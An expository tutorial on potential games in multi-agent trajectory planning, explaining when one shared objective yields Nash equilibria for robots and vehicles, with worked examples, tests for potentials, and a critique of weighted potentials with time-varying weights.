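# Potential games in multi-agent control: when one scalar objective can stand for many agents' costs, and when it cannot

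## Several agents, several costs, and the idea of a potential

A potential game is a game with a single function, shared by all the players, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player alone changes strategy. The idea comes from game theory, and control engineers have applied it to groups of robots, drones and vehicles that share a space but have their own goals. Predicting or planning the behaviour of such a group normally means solving several optimisation problems at once, each of which depends on the answers to the others. If the group's interaction is a potential game, solving one problem is enough. For example, *Potential iLQR* (Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr, 2021) describes two quadcopters that started at roughly the same altitude and swapped places, changing altitude to get past each other. A single optimisation produced both trajectories.

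### From one controlled agent to several

A controlled agent has a state x, which for a quadcopter includes its position and velocity, and a control u, such as the thrust of its motors. Its dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and control into the next state, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k). Its cost adds up a charge for every time step over a horizon of T steps, plus a charge for where the agent ends:

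J = L_0(x_0, u_0) + … + L_{T−1}(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1}) + L_T(x_T).

A common choice for L is the squared distance to the goal plus the squared control effort. Finding the controls that minimize J, given the dynamics, is an optimal control problem, and engineers have good methods for solving it.

This no longer works when a second agent's trajectory affects the first agent's cost. In *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization*, a 2026 paper on small autonomous aircraft, Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues split each agent's cost into a private part, which depends on its own state and control, and a coupling cost for every other agent. One coupling cost they use is −c·ln(d² + η), where d is the distance between two aircraft, c sets the strength of the penalty and η is a tiny number that keeps it finite. The penalty rises as the aircraft get closer, so neither agent can work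 out its best trajectory without knowing the other's. Many planners have each agent predict what the other will do and plan around that prediction, but Kavuncu and colleagues object that an agent planning this way loses the ability to influence the other.

The alternative is to treat the situation as a dynamic game: several agents steer a system over time, each minimising its own accumulated cost. The usual notion of a solution comes from Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. A set of strategies, one per agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can lower its own cost by changing its strategy alone. In symbols, let a* be agent i's strategy and v* the strategies of everyone else. Then for every agent i and every alternative a,

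J_i(a*, v*) ≤ J_i(a, v*).

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. This condition matters in control because few engineers would want a drone to choose at random which side to pass on. Computing an equilibrium for N agents means solving N optimal control problems, each of which depends on the solutions of the other N − 1.

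A dynamic game also needs a definition of a strategy. An open-loop strategy fixes the controls at the start, as a function of time and the initial state. A feedback strategy chooses the control from the current state, so the agent can react to what has happened. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats these as the two ends of a range, with cases in between where agents observe some of the others but not all.

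For a single agent in a world without disturbances, the choice makes no difference because the best plan and the best rule produce the same trajectory. Rowold (2023) points out in *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios* that this is generally false with several agents, even when nothing unpredictable happens. If the other agents react to the state, an agent that changes the state also influences them, and it will take that into account. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) notes that feedback equilibria are also usually much harder to compute, except when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. Much of the robotics work therefore plans open-loop and replans every few moments from the new state, a practice known as receding horizon control. Kavuncu and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates a feedback equilibrium.

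Open-loop strategies are also convenient because, as Rowold observes, an open-loop game in discrete time is a static game, where each agent chooses its entire sequence of controls in a single stage. The theory of potentials was developed for static games, so it is best to begin with them.

### One function for everyone's incentives

Robert Rosenthal (1973), in *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria*, studied what are now called congestion games. Each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. Suppose three robots must each take corridor A or corridor B. Corridor A takes each robot 2, 4 or 6 minutes when one, two or three robots are in it, and corridor B takes 5, 6 or 7. Rosenthal defined a function that adds up, for each corridor, the cost at one user, at two users, and so on up to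 the actual number. With all three robots in A, it equals 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. If one robot moves to B, the function falls to 2 + 4 + 5 = 11. That robot's own cost also falls by 1, from 6 minutes to 5.

The same would hold with other numbers, because a robot that leaves a corridor removes the last term from that corridor's sum, and that term equals the robot's time there. When it enters the other corridor, it adds a new last term, which equals its new time. The function's lowest value is 11, and at that point no robot gains by switching, because a switch in either direction would give the moving robot a time of 6 minutes. The robots' total time is 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 minutes. This differs from 11 because a change in the function reflects only the moving robot's own time and leaves out the move's effect on the other robots.

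Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley (1996), in *Potential Games*, turned this property into a definition. A function P of all the agents' strategies is an exact potential if, for every agent i, any two of its strategies a and a′, and any strategies v of the others,

J_i(a, v) − J_i(a′, v) = P(a, v) − P(a′, v).

They also defined looser kinds of potential. A weighted potential satisfies the same equation with the right-hand side multiplied by a positive constant w_i for each agent. For example, recording one agent's cost in cents and another's in euros would turn an exact potential into a weighted one. An ordinal potential only has to match the sign of each change, so P falls exactly when the agent that moved has lowered its cost. From here on, "potential" without an adjective means the exact kind. Monderer and Shapley also showed that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to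 some congestion game.

The definition has an equivalent form that is often easier to use. In *Towards An Analytical Framework for Potential Games*, Guo and Zhang (2023) prove for a very general class of games that P is a potential if and only if each agent's cost equals P plus a remainder that depends only on the other agents' strategies. In the static case, this follows because J_i − P, by definition, stays the same when agent i changes its strategy, so it can depend only on the other agents' strategies.

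Such remainders have no effect on anyone's choices. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, illustrate this with the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers the opera and the other the football. They receive payoffs of 3 and 2 if both go to the opera, 2 and 3 if both go to the football, and nothing if they go to different events. If the first person receives an extra 1 whenever the second goes to the opera, the first person is better off in some outcomes. But for each choice the second person might make, the difference in payoff between the first person's two options is unchanged, so the two equilibria, both at the opera or both at the football, remain the same.

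Why does a minimiser of the potential have to be an equilibrium? Let (a*, v*) be a point where P is smallest. For any agent i and any alternative a,

J_i(a, v*) − J_i(a*, v*) = P(a, v*) − P(a*, v*) ≥ 0,

so agent i cannot lower its cost by deviating. That is the whole proof, and it works for weighted and ordinal potentials too, since it uses only the sign of the change. It does assume that P has a minimum. A finite game always supplies one. With continuous controls it is a condition to verify, and Qin and colleagues mention one way of meeting it, which is a potential that grows without bound as its arguments do.

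However, a Nash equilibrium need not minimise the potential. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and each can keep left or right. If both keep right, each has a cost of 0. If both keep left, each has a cost of 1 because the floor is worse there. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, each has a cost of 5. Their costs are identical, so the common cost is itself a potential, with its minimum at "both right". But "both left" is also an equilibrium, because a robot that switches alone raises its cost from 1 to 5. The robots would have to switch together to reach the better equilibrium, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium considers only changes by a single agent. Minimising the potential therefore finds some equilibria but may miss others.

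In robot navigation, the potential usually has many valleys, and a numerical solver tends to settle in the one nearest its starting guess. The bottom of a valley is only a local equilibrium, where no agent gains from a small change to its path but one might gain from a larger change. Imran, Peters and colleagues (2026) report in *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* that such equilibria can leave robots bunched together or overly cautious. They address this by starting the solver from several routes that pass the other agents on different sides.

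A potential also guarantees that agents in a finite game will reach an equilibrium if they take turns changing strategy, each only when the change lowers its own cost. Every such change lowers P, so the agents can never return to a combination of strategies they have left. Since there are finitely many combinations, the changes must stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium, where no agent can lower its cost by changing strategy alone. Monderer and Shapley called this the finite improvement property. It guarantees an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, which Nash's theorem does not. In games without a potential, agents who keep lowering their own costs may cycle through the same combinations forever.

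### Two agents passing

Two agents approach each other head-on and need a combined sideways clearance of 3 units. Agent 1 moves sideways by u1 and agent 2 by u2, in opposite directions, so the clearance still missing is the shortfall s = 3 − u1 − u2. Each agent pays for its own effort and for the shortfall:

J1 = u1² + b·s² and J2 = u2² + b·s².

The weight on clearance in the agents' costs is b, and we set b = 1. The square also penalizes too much clearance, which is a little artificial but keeps the algebra short. In the terms used above, this is a dynamic game with a single time step, where the state is the pair of sideways positions and the controls are the moves.

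The function P = u1² + u2² + s² is a potential because it equals J1 + u2², where agent 1 has no influence on u2², and also J2 + u1², where agent 2 has no influence on u1². To minimise P, we set its derivatives with respect to u1 and u2 to zero, which gives u1 = s and u2 = s. Then s = 3 − 2s, so u1 = u2 = s = 1. Each agent's cost is 2, made up of 1 for effort and 1 for the shortfall.

Does either gain by deviating? Hold u2 at 1. Agent 1 then pays

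u1² + (2 − u1)² = 2 + 2(u1 − 1)²,

which is smallest at u1 = 1. If agent 1 stays put and leaves the swerving to the other, the shortfall grows to 2 and it pays 4. If it moves by 2 and closes the gap completely, it also pays 4. By symmetry the same holds for agent 2. There is no other equilibrium here, because agent 1's best reply is u1 = (3 − u2)/2, agent 2's is u2 = (3 − u1)/2, and these two lines cross only once.

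One can also let the agents find the equilibrium by taking turns. Starting from no movement at all, where s = 3 and P = 9, each in turn makes its best reply:

| Move | Shortfall s afterwards | Mover's own cost | Potential P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 moves to 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 → 4.5 | 9 → 4.5 |
| Agent 2 moves to 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 → 1.125 | 4.5 → 3.375 |
| Agent 1 moves back to 1.125 | 1.125 | 2.8125 → 2.53125 | 3.375 → 3.09375 |

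In every row, the potential P falls by exactly as much as the mover's cost. In the third move, agent 1 reduces its effort and the shortfall grows, which raises agent 2's cost from 1.125 to about 1.83, yet P still falls. At the equilibrium, P is 3 while the two costs add up to 4, because P counts the shared shortfall once and the sum counts it twice. The equilibrium therefore need not minimize the total cost. Because the moves are continuous, the agents never quite reach the equilibrium by taking turns, but each turn cuts the gap between P and its minimum to a quarter of its previous size.

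### What the engineer gains

With a potential, the engineer can replace N coupled problems with one optimal control problem and use a solver built for a single agent. The combined problem still contains every agent's states and controls, but it is a much easier kind of problem. Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) explain in *PDO-Split* that general equilibrium solvers work repeatedly on all agents' optimality conditions at once, that the computation grows quickly with the number of agents and the length of the horizon, and that competing interests can make the solvers' steps oscillate or stall. In the single problem, each step can be judged by whether it lowers one objective. Before relying on this, the engineer has to check that a potential exists, which requires a separate test for dynamic games, and that it attains its minimum. The check has to cover the strategies the agents will really use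 because, as Guo and Zhang stress, a wider class of policies places stricter conditions on the dynamics and costs for a potential to exist. Zhang and colleagues judge that most real interactions are neither purely competitive nor exactly potential. In highway merging, for example, drivers all want to avoid a crash but still compete a little over who goes first.

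## Testing whether an interaction has a potential

In the strict sense, a potential dynamic game is a dynamic game with an exact potential, which must match changes in the agents' accumulated costs. In continuous time, it is usually called a potential differential game. Kavuncu and colleagues use a broader definition from Alejandra Fonseca-Morales and Onésimo Hernández-Lerma, under which a game qualifies if the solutions of some optimal control problem are Nash equilibria of the game. The objective of that problem need not match changes in any agent's costs.

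A simple chase shows how the two definitions differ. Agent 1's cost is J1 = u1² + u1·u2 and agent 2's is J2 = u2² − u1·u2, so agent 2 can lower its cost by moving in the same direction as agent 1, while agent 1 can lower its cost by moving the opposite way. Agent 1's best reply is u1 = −u2/2 and agent 2's is u2 = u1/2, so the only equilibrium is u1 = u2 = 0. Minimising u1² + u2² gives the same answer, so the chase meets the broader definition. But u1² + u2² is not an exact potential. If agent 2 has moved by 1 and agent 1 changes its move from 0 to −0.5, agent 1's cost falls from 0 to −0.25, while the function rises from 1 to 1.25.

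Taken literally, the broader definition admits every game that has an open-loop equilibrium without randomisation, because the squared distance from that equilibrium is an objective that is minimised there. But writing down this objective requires already knowing the equilibrium. An engineer needs to derive the objective from the costs, and the usual methods rely on the exact match. For instance, in *Deterministic Markov Nash Equilibria for Potential Discrete-Time Stochastic Games*, Fonseca-Morales (2022) starts from the broader definition and then looks for a function that satisfies the strict one.

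### Splitting each agent's cost

In continuous time, agent i's cost is

J_i = ∫ L_i(x, u, t) dt + S_i(x(T)),

where L_i is its running cost, S_i is its terminal cost, and x and u collect the states and controls of all the agents. (In discrete time a sum replaces the integral and the argument is the same.) The decomposition test asks whether, for every agent i,

L_i(x, u, t) = p(x, u, t) + c_i(x_{−i}, u_{−i}, t) and S_i(x(T)) = s̄(x(T)) + s_i(x_{−i}(T)).

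The subscript −i means "everyone except agent i". The functions p and s̄ must be the same for all agents. The remainders c_i and s_i may differ from agent to agent, but they must not involve agent i's own state or control. Kavuncu and colleagues prove that if the costs split in this way, and each agent's control moves only its own state, then any open-loop plan that minimises

P = ∫ p(x, u, t) dt + s̄(x(T))

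is a Nash equilibrium. The engineer can check the split by reading the cost formulas, without solving for a single trajectory.

To prove this, let u* be a plan that minimises P, and let x* be the resulting trajectory. Suppose agent i switches to another plan while the others keep theirs, producing a new trajectory x. Since u* minimises P, P is at least as large on x as on x*. Now add agent i's accumulated remainder on x, ∫ c_i dt + s_i, to both sides of this inequality. The side for x becomes J_i after the switch. The side for x* becomes J_i before the switch, provided that the remainder has the same value on both trajectories. Then J_i before the switch is no larger than J_i after it, so agent i has not gained.

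The argument depends on that proviso. The remainder contains the other agents' states and controls. Their controls stay the same because they follow plans fixed at the start, which is one reason feedback policies need separate treatment. Their states stay the same only if agent i cannot affect them. This is the assumption of decoupled dynamics, under which each agent's state obeys its own equation, ẋ_i = f_i(x_i, u_i, t), with no other agent's state or control in it. The assumption is usually reasonable for cars or robots that do not touch.

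It can fail for quadcopters, because one flying above another pushes air down onto the lower one. Suppose agent 1 chooses a thrust u1 and has cost (u1 − 1)². The downwash pushes agent 2 off its height by u1, and agent 2 corrects by u2, which leaves an error x2 = u1 − u2. Agent 2's cost is u2² + x2². The costs still split, with (u1 − 1)² + u2² + x2² as the shared function and −u2² − x2² as agent 1's remainder, which contains only agent 2's control and state. Minimising the shared function gives u1 = 2/3 and u2 = 1/3. However, this is not an equilibrium, because agent 1's cost is 1/9 and choosing u1 = 1 would reduce it to zero. The minimiser has a lower u1 because that reduces agent 2's error, which is not part of agent 1's cost.

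With decoupled dynamics, the remainder J_i − P depends only on the other agents' plans, so P is an exact potential, which is more than the broader definition requires. Guo and Zhang prove a version of this result for what they call distributed games, where random disturbances act on the agents and each agent may react to its own state but not to anyone else's. The agents can have quite different dynamics, but agent i still cannot influence the others' states, so its actions do not affect the expected value of its remainder.

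The split is a sufficient condition, but some potential games do not satisfy it. Suppose a near miss between two robots adds the same amount to each robot's cost, but robot 1 incurs it immediately and robot 2 incurs it one time step later. These added costs do not match at each instant, but their totals over time do, except for any amount that falls after the horizon.

### Derivatives and loops

Costs do not always come in a form that splits at sight. If they are smooth, there is a mechanical check. Zazo, Valcarcel Macua and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Potential Games with Constraints*, set out the standard version for static games. When the costs are twice continuously differentiable and the set of possible moves is open and convex, a potential exists if and only if, for every pair of agents i and j,

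∂²J_i/∂u_i∂u_j = ∂²J_j/∂u_i∂u_j.

In words, agent j's move must alter agent i's marginal cost of moving by as much as agent i's move alters agent j's.

The condition is necessary because a potential has the same slope as J_i in the direction of agent i's own move. Both sides of the equation are therefore the same second derivative of P, taken in a different order. To see why it is also sufficient, collect each agent's slope with respect to its own move into one vector:

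F = (∂J_1/∂u_1, …, ∂J_N/∂u_N).

Game theorists call F the pseudo-gradient. It resembles the gradient of a function, but each entry comes from a different agent's cost. The test is whether the Jacobian of F, its matrix of derivatives, is symmetric. If it is, F is the gradient of some function. Physicists call such a field conservative, meaning that the total of F along a path depends only on where the path starts and ends, as with work done against gravity.

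This also supplies a construction. Pick any starting point a, walk in a straight line to u, and add up the slopes on the way:

P(u) = ∫₀¹ Σ_i (∂J_i/∂u_i)(a + r(u − a)) · (u_i − a_i) dr.

In the passing example, with b = 1, the pseudo-gradient is F = (2u1 − 2s, 2u2 − 2s). Since s = 3 − u1 − u2, both cross-derivatives equal 2 and the test succeeds. Integrating from a = (0, 0) gives

u1² + u2² − 6(u1 + u2) + (u1 + u2)²,

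which is the earlier potential u1² + u2² + s² minus the constant 9. For the chase, the cross-derivatives are 1 and −1, so no exact potential exists, however cleverly one looks for it.

For dynamic games with decoupled dynamics, Guo and Zhang apply the same test separately to the running cost and the terminal cost. For the running cost, they treat each agent's state and control together as its move. The straight-line integral then gives p and s̄. The test still depends on the dynamics being decoupled. In the downwash example, neither agent's cost contains a product of the two agents' variables, so every cross-derivative is zero and the game passes the test on states and controls. But after substituting x2 = u1 − u2, the cross-derivatives with respect to the controls are 0 for agent 1 and −2 for agent 2, so the game fails the test.

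Finite games have no derivatives, but they have a discrete counterpart, due to Monderer and Shapley. Take two agents, two options for each, and hold everyone else fixed. Agent 1 switches, agent 2 switches, agent 1 switches back and agent 2 switches back, which returns them to where they started. At each step, record the change in the cost of the agent that moved. If a potential exists, these four numbers are changes in P around a closed loop, so they must add up to zero. Here is the loop for the passing example when each agent can only stay put or move by 1:

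| Move | Mover's cost | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes from 0 to 1 | 9 → 5 | −4 |
| Agent 2 goes from 0 to 1 | 4 → 2 | −2 |
| Agent 1 goes back to 0 | 2 → 4 | +2 |
| Agent 2 goes back to 0 | 5 → 9 | +4 |

If a game has a potential, the movers' cost changes around every four-step loop sum to zero. Conversely, if every such loop sums to zero, the game has a potential. Longer loops need no separate check because one can divide them into four-step loops, and the cost changes along shared edges cancel. One can then define P at any combination of strategies by starting from a fixed combination, changing one agent's strategy at a time, and adding up the movers' cost changes. With two agents and ten options each, there are 45 × 45 = 2,025 four-step loops, but checking the 81 that pass through one chosen starting combination is enough.

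Wireless engineering has many finite games of this kind. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (Yamamoto, 2015) collects games that researchers have proved to have potentials, many of them about assigning radio channels. Suppose two links each choose channel A or B and interfere if they choose the same one. Interference adds four units to link 1's cost and two to link 2's. Starting with both on A, the links take turns switching channels, link 1 first, until both are back on A. The changes in the switching link's cost are −4, +2, −4 and +2. They add up to −4, so the game has no exact potential, although rescaling the costs would give it one. If interference adds the same amount to both links' costs, the sum is zero. Any preference a link has for one channel over the other doesn't affect the sum, because the change it causes when the link switches is cancelled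 when the link switches back.

The derivative test is the loop test applied to a very small loop. If agent 1 moves by h, agent 2 moves by k, and then they move back in the same order, the four changes in the moving agent's cost add up to approximately hk times the difference between the two cross-derivatives.

### Robots that avoid each other

In navigation problems, an agent's running cost typically consists of a private part and its coupling costs:

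L_i = K_i(x_i, u_i) + Σ_{j≠i} C_ij(x_i, x_j).

The private part K_i is usually a tracking cost, which penalises control effort and distance from the goal. C_ij penalises agent i for coming too close to agent j. Kavuncu and colleagues set it to (d − d_prox)² when the distance d between the two agents is below a threshold d_prox, which is 2.4 metres in their simulations, and to zero otherwise. The terminal cost S_i depends only on where agent i ends up.

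Their theorem is that such a game has a potential if the dynamics are decoupled and the coupling costs are symmetric,

C_ij(x_i, x_j) = C_ji(x_j, x_i),

for every pair of agents. The potential is the sum of all the tracking costs plus each pair's collision cost, counted once. For three agents,

p = K_1 + K_2 + K_3 + C_12 + C_13 + C_23 and s̄ = S_1 + S_2 + S_3.

The remainders simply subtract whatever does not concern the agent:

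- c_1 = −K_2 − K_3 − C_23
- c_2 = −K_1 − K_3 − C_13
- c_3 = −K_1 − K_2 − C_12

For agent 1, p + c_1 leaves K_1 + C_12 + C_13, which is its running cost. For agent 2, p + c_2 leaves K_2 + C_12 + C_23. Agent 2's running cost contains C_21 instead of C_12, so the proof uses symmetry to equate the two. The terminal remainders work the same way; for example, s_1 = −S_2 − S_3.

Suppose agent 1 is 2.0 metres from agent 2 and 2.2 metres from agent 3, and agents 2 and 3 are 3 metres apart. With the 2.4-metre threshold, the proximity costs are 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 for agent 1, 0.16 for agent 2 and 0.04 for agent 3. The collision part of p is 0.20, half the agents' total. If agent 1 moves to 2.2 metres from agent 2 and 2.1 metres from agent 3, its proximity cost falls by 0.07, to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The collision part of p also falls by 0.07, but the agents' total falls by 0.14. Counting each pair twice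 in the objective would therefore double the weight each agent gives to avoiding collisions relative to its own tracking cost.

Symmetry requires the two agents in each pair to penalise closeness to each other equally, but the penalty can vary between pairs. Agents 1 and 2 may penalise it ten times as heavily as agents 1 and 3 do. The robots and their goals can also differ, since the tracking costs can be anything. Kavuncu and colleagues mention minimum time and minimum fuel as alternatives. But a pedestrian and a truck probably do not penalise a near miss equally, and the paper leaves open what happens under general asymmetric couplings.

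The derivative test shows that exact symmetry is a slightly stronger condition than necessary. C_ij and C_ji may differ by any terms that involve only one of the two agents, because such terms have zero cross-derivative. For example, the potential still exists if robot 1's cost includes a penalty for robot 2 blocking a doorway, regardless of where robot 1 is, because robot 1 cannot affect that penalty. The collision penalty above does not meet the derivative test's smoothness condition, since its second derivative jumps at the threshold distance. The decomposition test is better for such costs because it needs no derivatives.

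### When agents move a shared state

Some agents cannot avoid changing each other's states. Robots carrying a beam together share the beam's position, and households drawing on one battery share its charge. Economists studied such problems well before roboticists did, since firms that fish the same lake or sell in the same market face similar ones.

An early reference is Dechert's *Optimal control problems from second-order difference equations* (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 1978), which addresses the inverse problem of finding a control problem whose solutions obey a given equation linking three successive states. The equilibrium conditions of a dynamic game often reduce to equations of this type, so solving the inverse problem can turn a game into a control problem. According to the literature review in Prasad and Reddy's *Open-loop potential difference games with inequality constraints*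 (2022), Slade looked in 1994 for a single function that competing firms jointly optimise, in both static and dynamic markets. Later work, including the 2018 paper by Fonseca-Morales and Hernández-Lerma, covered random disturbances and continuous time. Zazo and colleagues added constraints on states and actions and applied the theory to smart grids and to networks of battery-powered relays.

Prasad and Reddy give a test for open-loop games in which every agent's control can move a common state x. The cross-derivatives with respect to the controls must agree, as before. In addition, all agents' running costs must have the same derivative with respect to the state,

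∂L_i/∂x = ∂L_j/∂x,

and likewise for their terminal costs. The remainder can then contain only the other agents' controls. It cannot contain the state, because agent i could change that. The downwash example fails this test, since agent 2 cares about x2 and agent 1 does not.

An example that passes appears in Domínguez Corella and Hernández-Lerma (2019), *The maximum principle for discrete-time control systems and applications to dynamic games*, although they do not present it as a potential game. N agents push a common state according to x_{t+1} = x_t + u_1 + … + u_N, and at each step agent i has a charge of ½(x² + u_i²), discounted by a factor δ per step. Everyone's charge for the state is the same, so a potential is available: the discounted sum of ½(x² + u_1² + … + u_N²). Domínguez Corella and Hernández-Lerma instead work through each agent's own optimality conditions. They arrive at

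δx_{t+1} − (1 + (1 + N)δ)x_t + x_{t−1} = 0,

which is an equation of the type in Dechert's title, and minimising the potential leads to the same one. With two agents and δ = 0.5, the state shrinks to about 44% of its previous value at every step, and each agent does half of the pushing.

Zazo and colleagues use a weaker condition that compares two controls at the same state, although a different control normally leads to different later states. They state their decomposition for general dynamics and let agent i's remainder contain any parts of the state that do not enter agent i's own objective. The downwash example, repeated at every time step, satisfies their condition, but minimising the resulting function does not give an equilibrium. The condition must also require that agent i cannot affect the parts of the state in its remainder.

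Prasad and Reddy's condition, by contrast, can be stricter than necessary. Suppose two robots hold a beam at position x = u1 + u2, and robot 1 wants it at 1 while robot 2 wants it at −1. They pay u1² + (x − 1)² and u2² + (x + 1)². Their derivatives with respect to x differ, so the test fails. But if one substitutes x = u1 + u2 first, both cross-derivatives with respect to the controls equal 2, and the game has the potential

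P = u1² + u2² − 2u1 + 2u2 + (u1 + u2)².

Its minimum is at u1 = 1 and u2 = −1, which is also the equilibrium. There the robots pull equally hard in opposite directions, and the beam stays at 0.

For open-loop games with smooth costs, the most reliable check is therefore to substitute the dynamics into the accumulated costs and apply the derivative test to the controls alone. This takes a lot of work because the test has to compare every control of one agent with every control of another, including those at different times. For two agents with one control each and a horizon of 50 steps, there are 2,500 pairs of cross-derivatives, and the two derivatives in each pair have to agree for every possible plan.

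## Unequal concern for one another, and shared constraints

The two wireless links failed the loop test because interference added four units to link 1's cost and only two to link 2's. Doubling all of link 2's costs turns the changes around the loop into −4, +4, −4 and +4, which add up to zero. Link 2's choices stay the same, because the choice that minimises a cost also minimises twice that cost. *Strategic Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Domains* (Bhatt, Jia and Mehr, 2023) uses this kind of rescaling to plan for robots whose costs put different weights on keeping apart.

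### Rescaling the costs

The running costs are those of the navigation problem, with a coefficient in front of each coupling:

L_i = K_i(x_i, u_i) + Σ_{j≠i} c_ij·C_ij(x_i, x_j).

The coupling costs are still symmetric, C_ij = C_ji, but the positive coefficients c_ij and c_ji may differ. If c_12 is larger than c_21, a near miss between agents 1 and 2 adds more to agent 1's cost than to agent 2's. The dynamics are decoupled and the plans are open-loop.

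Bhatt and colleagues call their class of games weighted constrained potential dynamic games. Each agent i has a fixed weight w_i, and when it alone switches plans, its cost changes by w_i times the change in a weighted potential P. This has to hold only for switches between plans that satisfy all the constraints, such as a minimum distance between robots.

Two agents with costs of this form always have such a P. Its running cost is

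p = c_21·K_1 + c_12·K_2 + c_12·c_21·C_12,

so each agent's tracking cost carries the other agent's coefficient. Dividing by c_21 gives K_1 + c_12·C_12, which is agent 1's running cost, plus a term that involves only agent 2. Dividing by c_12 does the same for agent 2. The weights are therefore w_1 = 1/c_21 and w_2 = 1/c_12.

In the passing example, let the weight on clearance be b = 1 for agent 1 and b = 3 for agent 2:

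J1 = u1² + s² and J2 = u2² + 3s².

The formula gives P = 3u1² + u2² + 3s². P equals 3·J1 plus a term in u2 alone, and also J2 plus a term in u1 alone. Setting the derivatives to zero gives u1 = s and u2 = 3s, so s = 3 − 4s. The equilibrium is u1 = 0.6 and u2 = 1.8, with a shortfall of 0.6. Agent 2 swerves three times as far as agent 1. Agent 1's cost is 0.72, compared with 2 when both had b = 1, so it benefits from agent 2's caution. Agent 2's cost is 4.32.

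Averaging the two weights and minimising u1² + u2² + 2s² would be a mistake. The shortfall is again 0.6, but each agent moves by 1.2. Agent 1's cost is then 1.8, which it could reduce to 1.62 by moving only 0.9.

### More than two agents

For larger groups, Bhatt and colleagues identify two structures that work. In one, each agent treats all the others alike, so c_ij = c_i. A nervous driver, for example, keeps well away from everybody. In their simulation of three vehicles swapping places, Agent 1 had a high coefficient and deviated more from its direct path than the other two did. In the other, all the agents treat a given agent alike, so c_ij = c_j. This would describe a warehouse where every robot keeps well away from a forklift.

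The paper proves these cases separately and does not give a general condition, but one is easy to derive. Multiply each agent's cost by a positive number β_i. The rescaled couplings are symmetric if, for every pair,

β_i·c_ij = β_j·c_ji.

The earlier result for symmetric couplings then applies to the rescaled costs. The potential has the running cost

p = Σ_i β_i·K_i + Σ_{i<j} β_i·c_ij·C_ij,

and each agent's weight is w_i = 1/β_i. All three cases fit:

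- For two agents, β_1 = c_21 and β_2 = c_12.
- If each agent treats all the others alike, β_i = 1/c_i, and every rescaled coefficient equals 1.
- If all the others treat each agent alike, β_i = c_i, and the rescaled coefficient for a pair is c_i·c_j.

(For agents that treat all others alike, the published formula instead multiplies each tracking cost by the product of everyone else's coefficients. That is the same potential up to a common factor, but with ten agents and coefficients of 10 it puts 10⁹ in front of the tracking costs and 10¹⁰ in front of the couplings, where 0.1 and 1 would do.)

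The condition is also necessary when the coupling is a penalty on distance. If only agents i and j change plans, in a four-step loop, their private costs and their couplings to everyone else cancel from the sum around the loop. The sum is then β_j·c_ji − β_i·c_ij multiplied by a number that depends on the loop and is not always zero, so it can be zero for every loop only if β_j·c_ji = β_i·c_ij.

With three agents there are three equations:

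β_1·c_12 = β_2·c_21, β_2·c_23 = β_3·c_32 and β_3·c_31 = β_1·c_13.

Multiply the left-hand sides together and the right-hand sides together, and the β's drop out:

c_12·c_23·c_31 = c_21·c_32·c_13.

Conversely, if this holds, one can set β_1 = 1, find β_2 from the first equation and β_3 from the second, and the third equation then holds too. The product of the coefficients around the triangle must be the same in both directions.

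This condition is easy to violate. Suppose agent 1 cares twice as much about agent 2 as agent 2 does about agent 1, and the same holds for agent 2 towards agent 3 and for agent 3 towards agent 1. Then c_12 = c_23 = c_31 = 2 and c_21 = c_32 = c_13 = 1, and the products are 8 and 1. The first equation gives β_2 = 2β_1, the second gives β_3 = 4β_1, and the third then gives 8β_1 = β_1. No positive β_1 satisfies this, although any two of these agents on their own would have a weighted potential. The three may still have an equilibrium, but the engineer cannot find it by minimising a potential of this kind.

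If every pair in a larger group interacts, it is enough to check the triangles that contain one chosen agent, which is 36 triangles for ten agents. In a convoy where each vehicle interacts only with its immediate neighbours, the interactions form no closed loops, so any positive coefficients work. One can fix β for the first vehicle and then find it for each subsequent vehicle in turn.

Rescaling cannot help if only one agent in a pair cares about the distance, because zero times any positive β is still zero. It also cannot help if one agent wants to be close and the other wants to get away, a case covered in the discussion of opposed interests. Rescaling also requires the two agents' coupling costs to have the same shape. If robot 1 objects to distances below 2 metres and robot 2 to distances below 3, then at 2.5 metres only robot 2 has a coupling cost. Bhatt and colleagues leave different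 functional forms to future work.

### Why the weights must not change over time

In the published definition, an agent's weight may differ from one time step to the next. The paper's main theorem is that minimising P still gives a generalized Nash equilibrium. The theorem is false if weights can vary in this way, and a counterexample needs only one agent.

With only one agent, an equilibrium is a plan that minimises the agent's total cost. Suppose the agent chooses u at a cost of u², which moves its state to x = u, and one step later it incurs a cost of (x − 1)². With equal weights, the function to minimise, P, is the agent's actual cost, u² + (u − 1)², which is smallest at u = 1/2. Multiplying the two stage costs by 1 and 3 instead gives P = u² + 3(u − 1)². This satisfies the published definition with w equal to 1 and then 1/3, because w converts changes in P back into changes in cost.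 But its minimum is at u = 3/4, where the agent's actual cost is 0.625 instead of 0.5. Multiplying all the agent's costs by the same positive number would preserve its preferences, but multiplying only the later cost by 3 gives the future more weight than the agent does.

The error is in the paper's appendix, which compares the optimality conditions of the game with those of the single control problem. Both sets of conditions contain multipliers, which measure how much a small change in the next state is worth. Write λ_k for agent i's multiplier at step k, ξ_k for the one in the single problem and p_k for the potential's stage cost. Without the constraint terms, the conditions for agent i's state are

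∂L_i,k/∂x_k + λ_k·∂f/∂x_k − λ_{k−1} = 0

and

∂p_k/∂x_k + ξ_k·∂f/∂x_k − ξ_{k−1} = 0.

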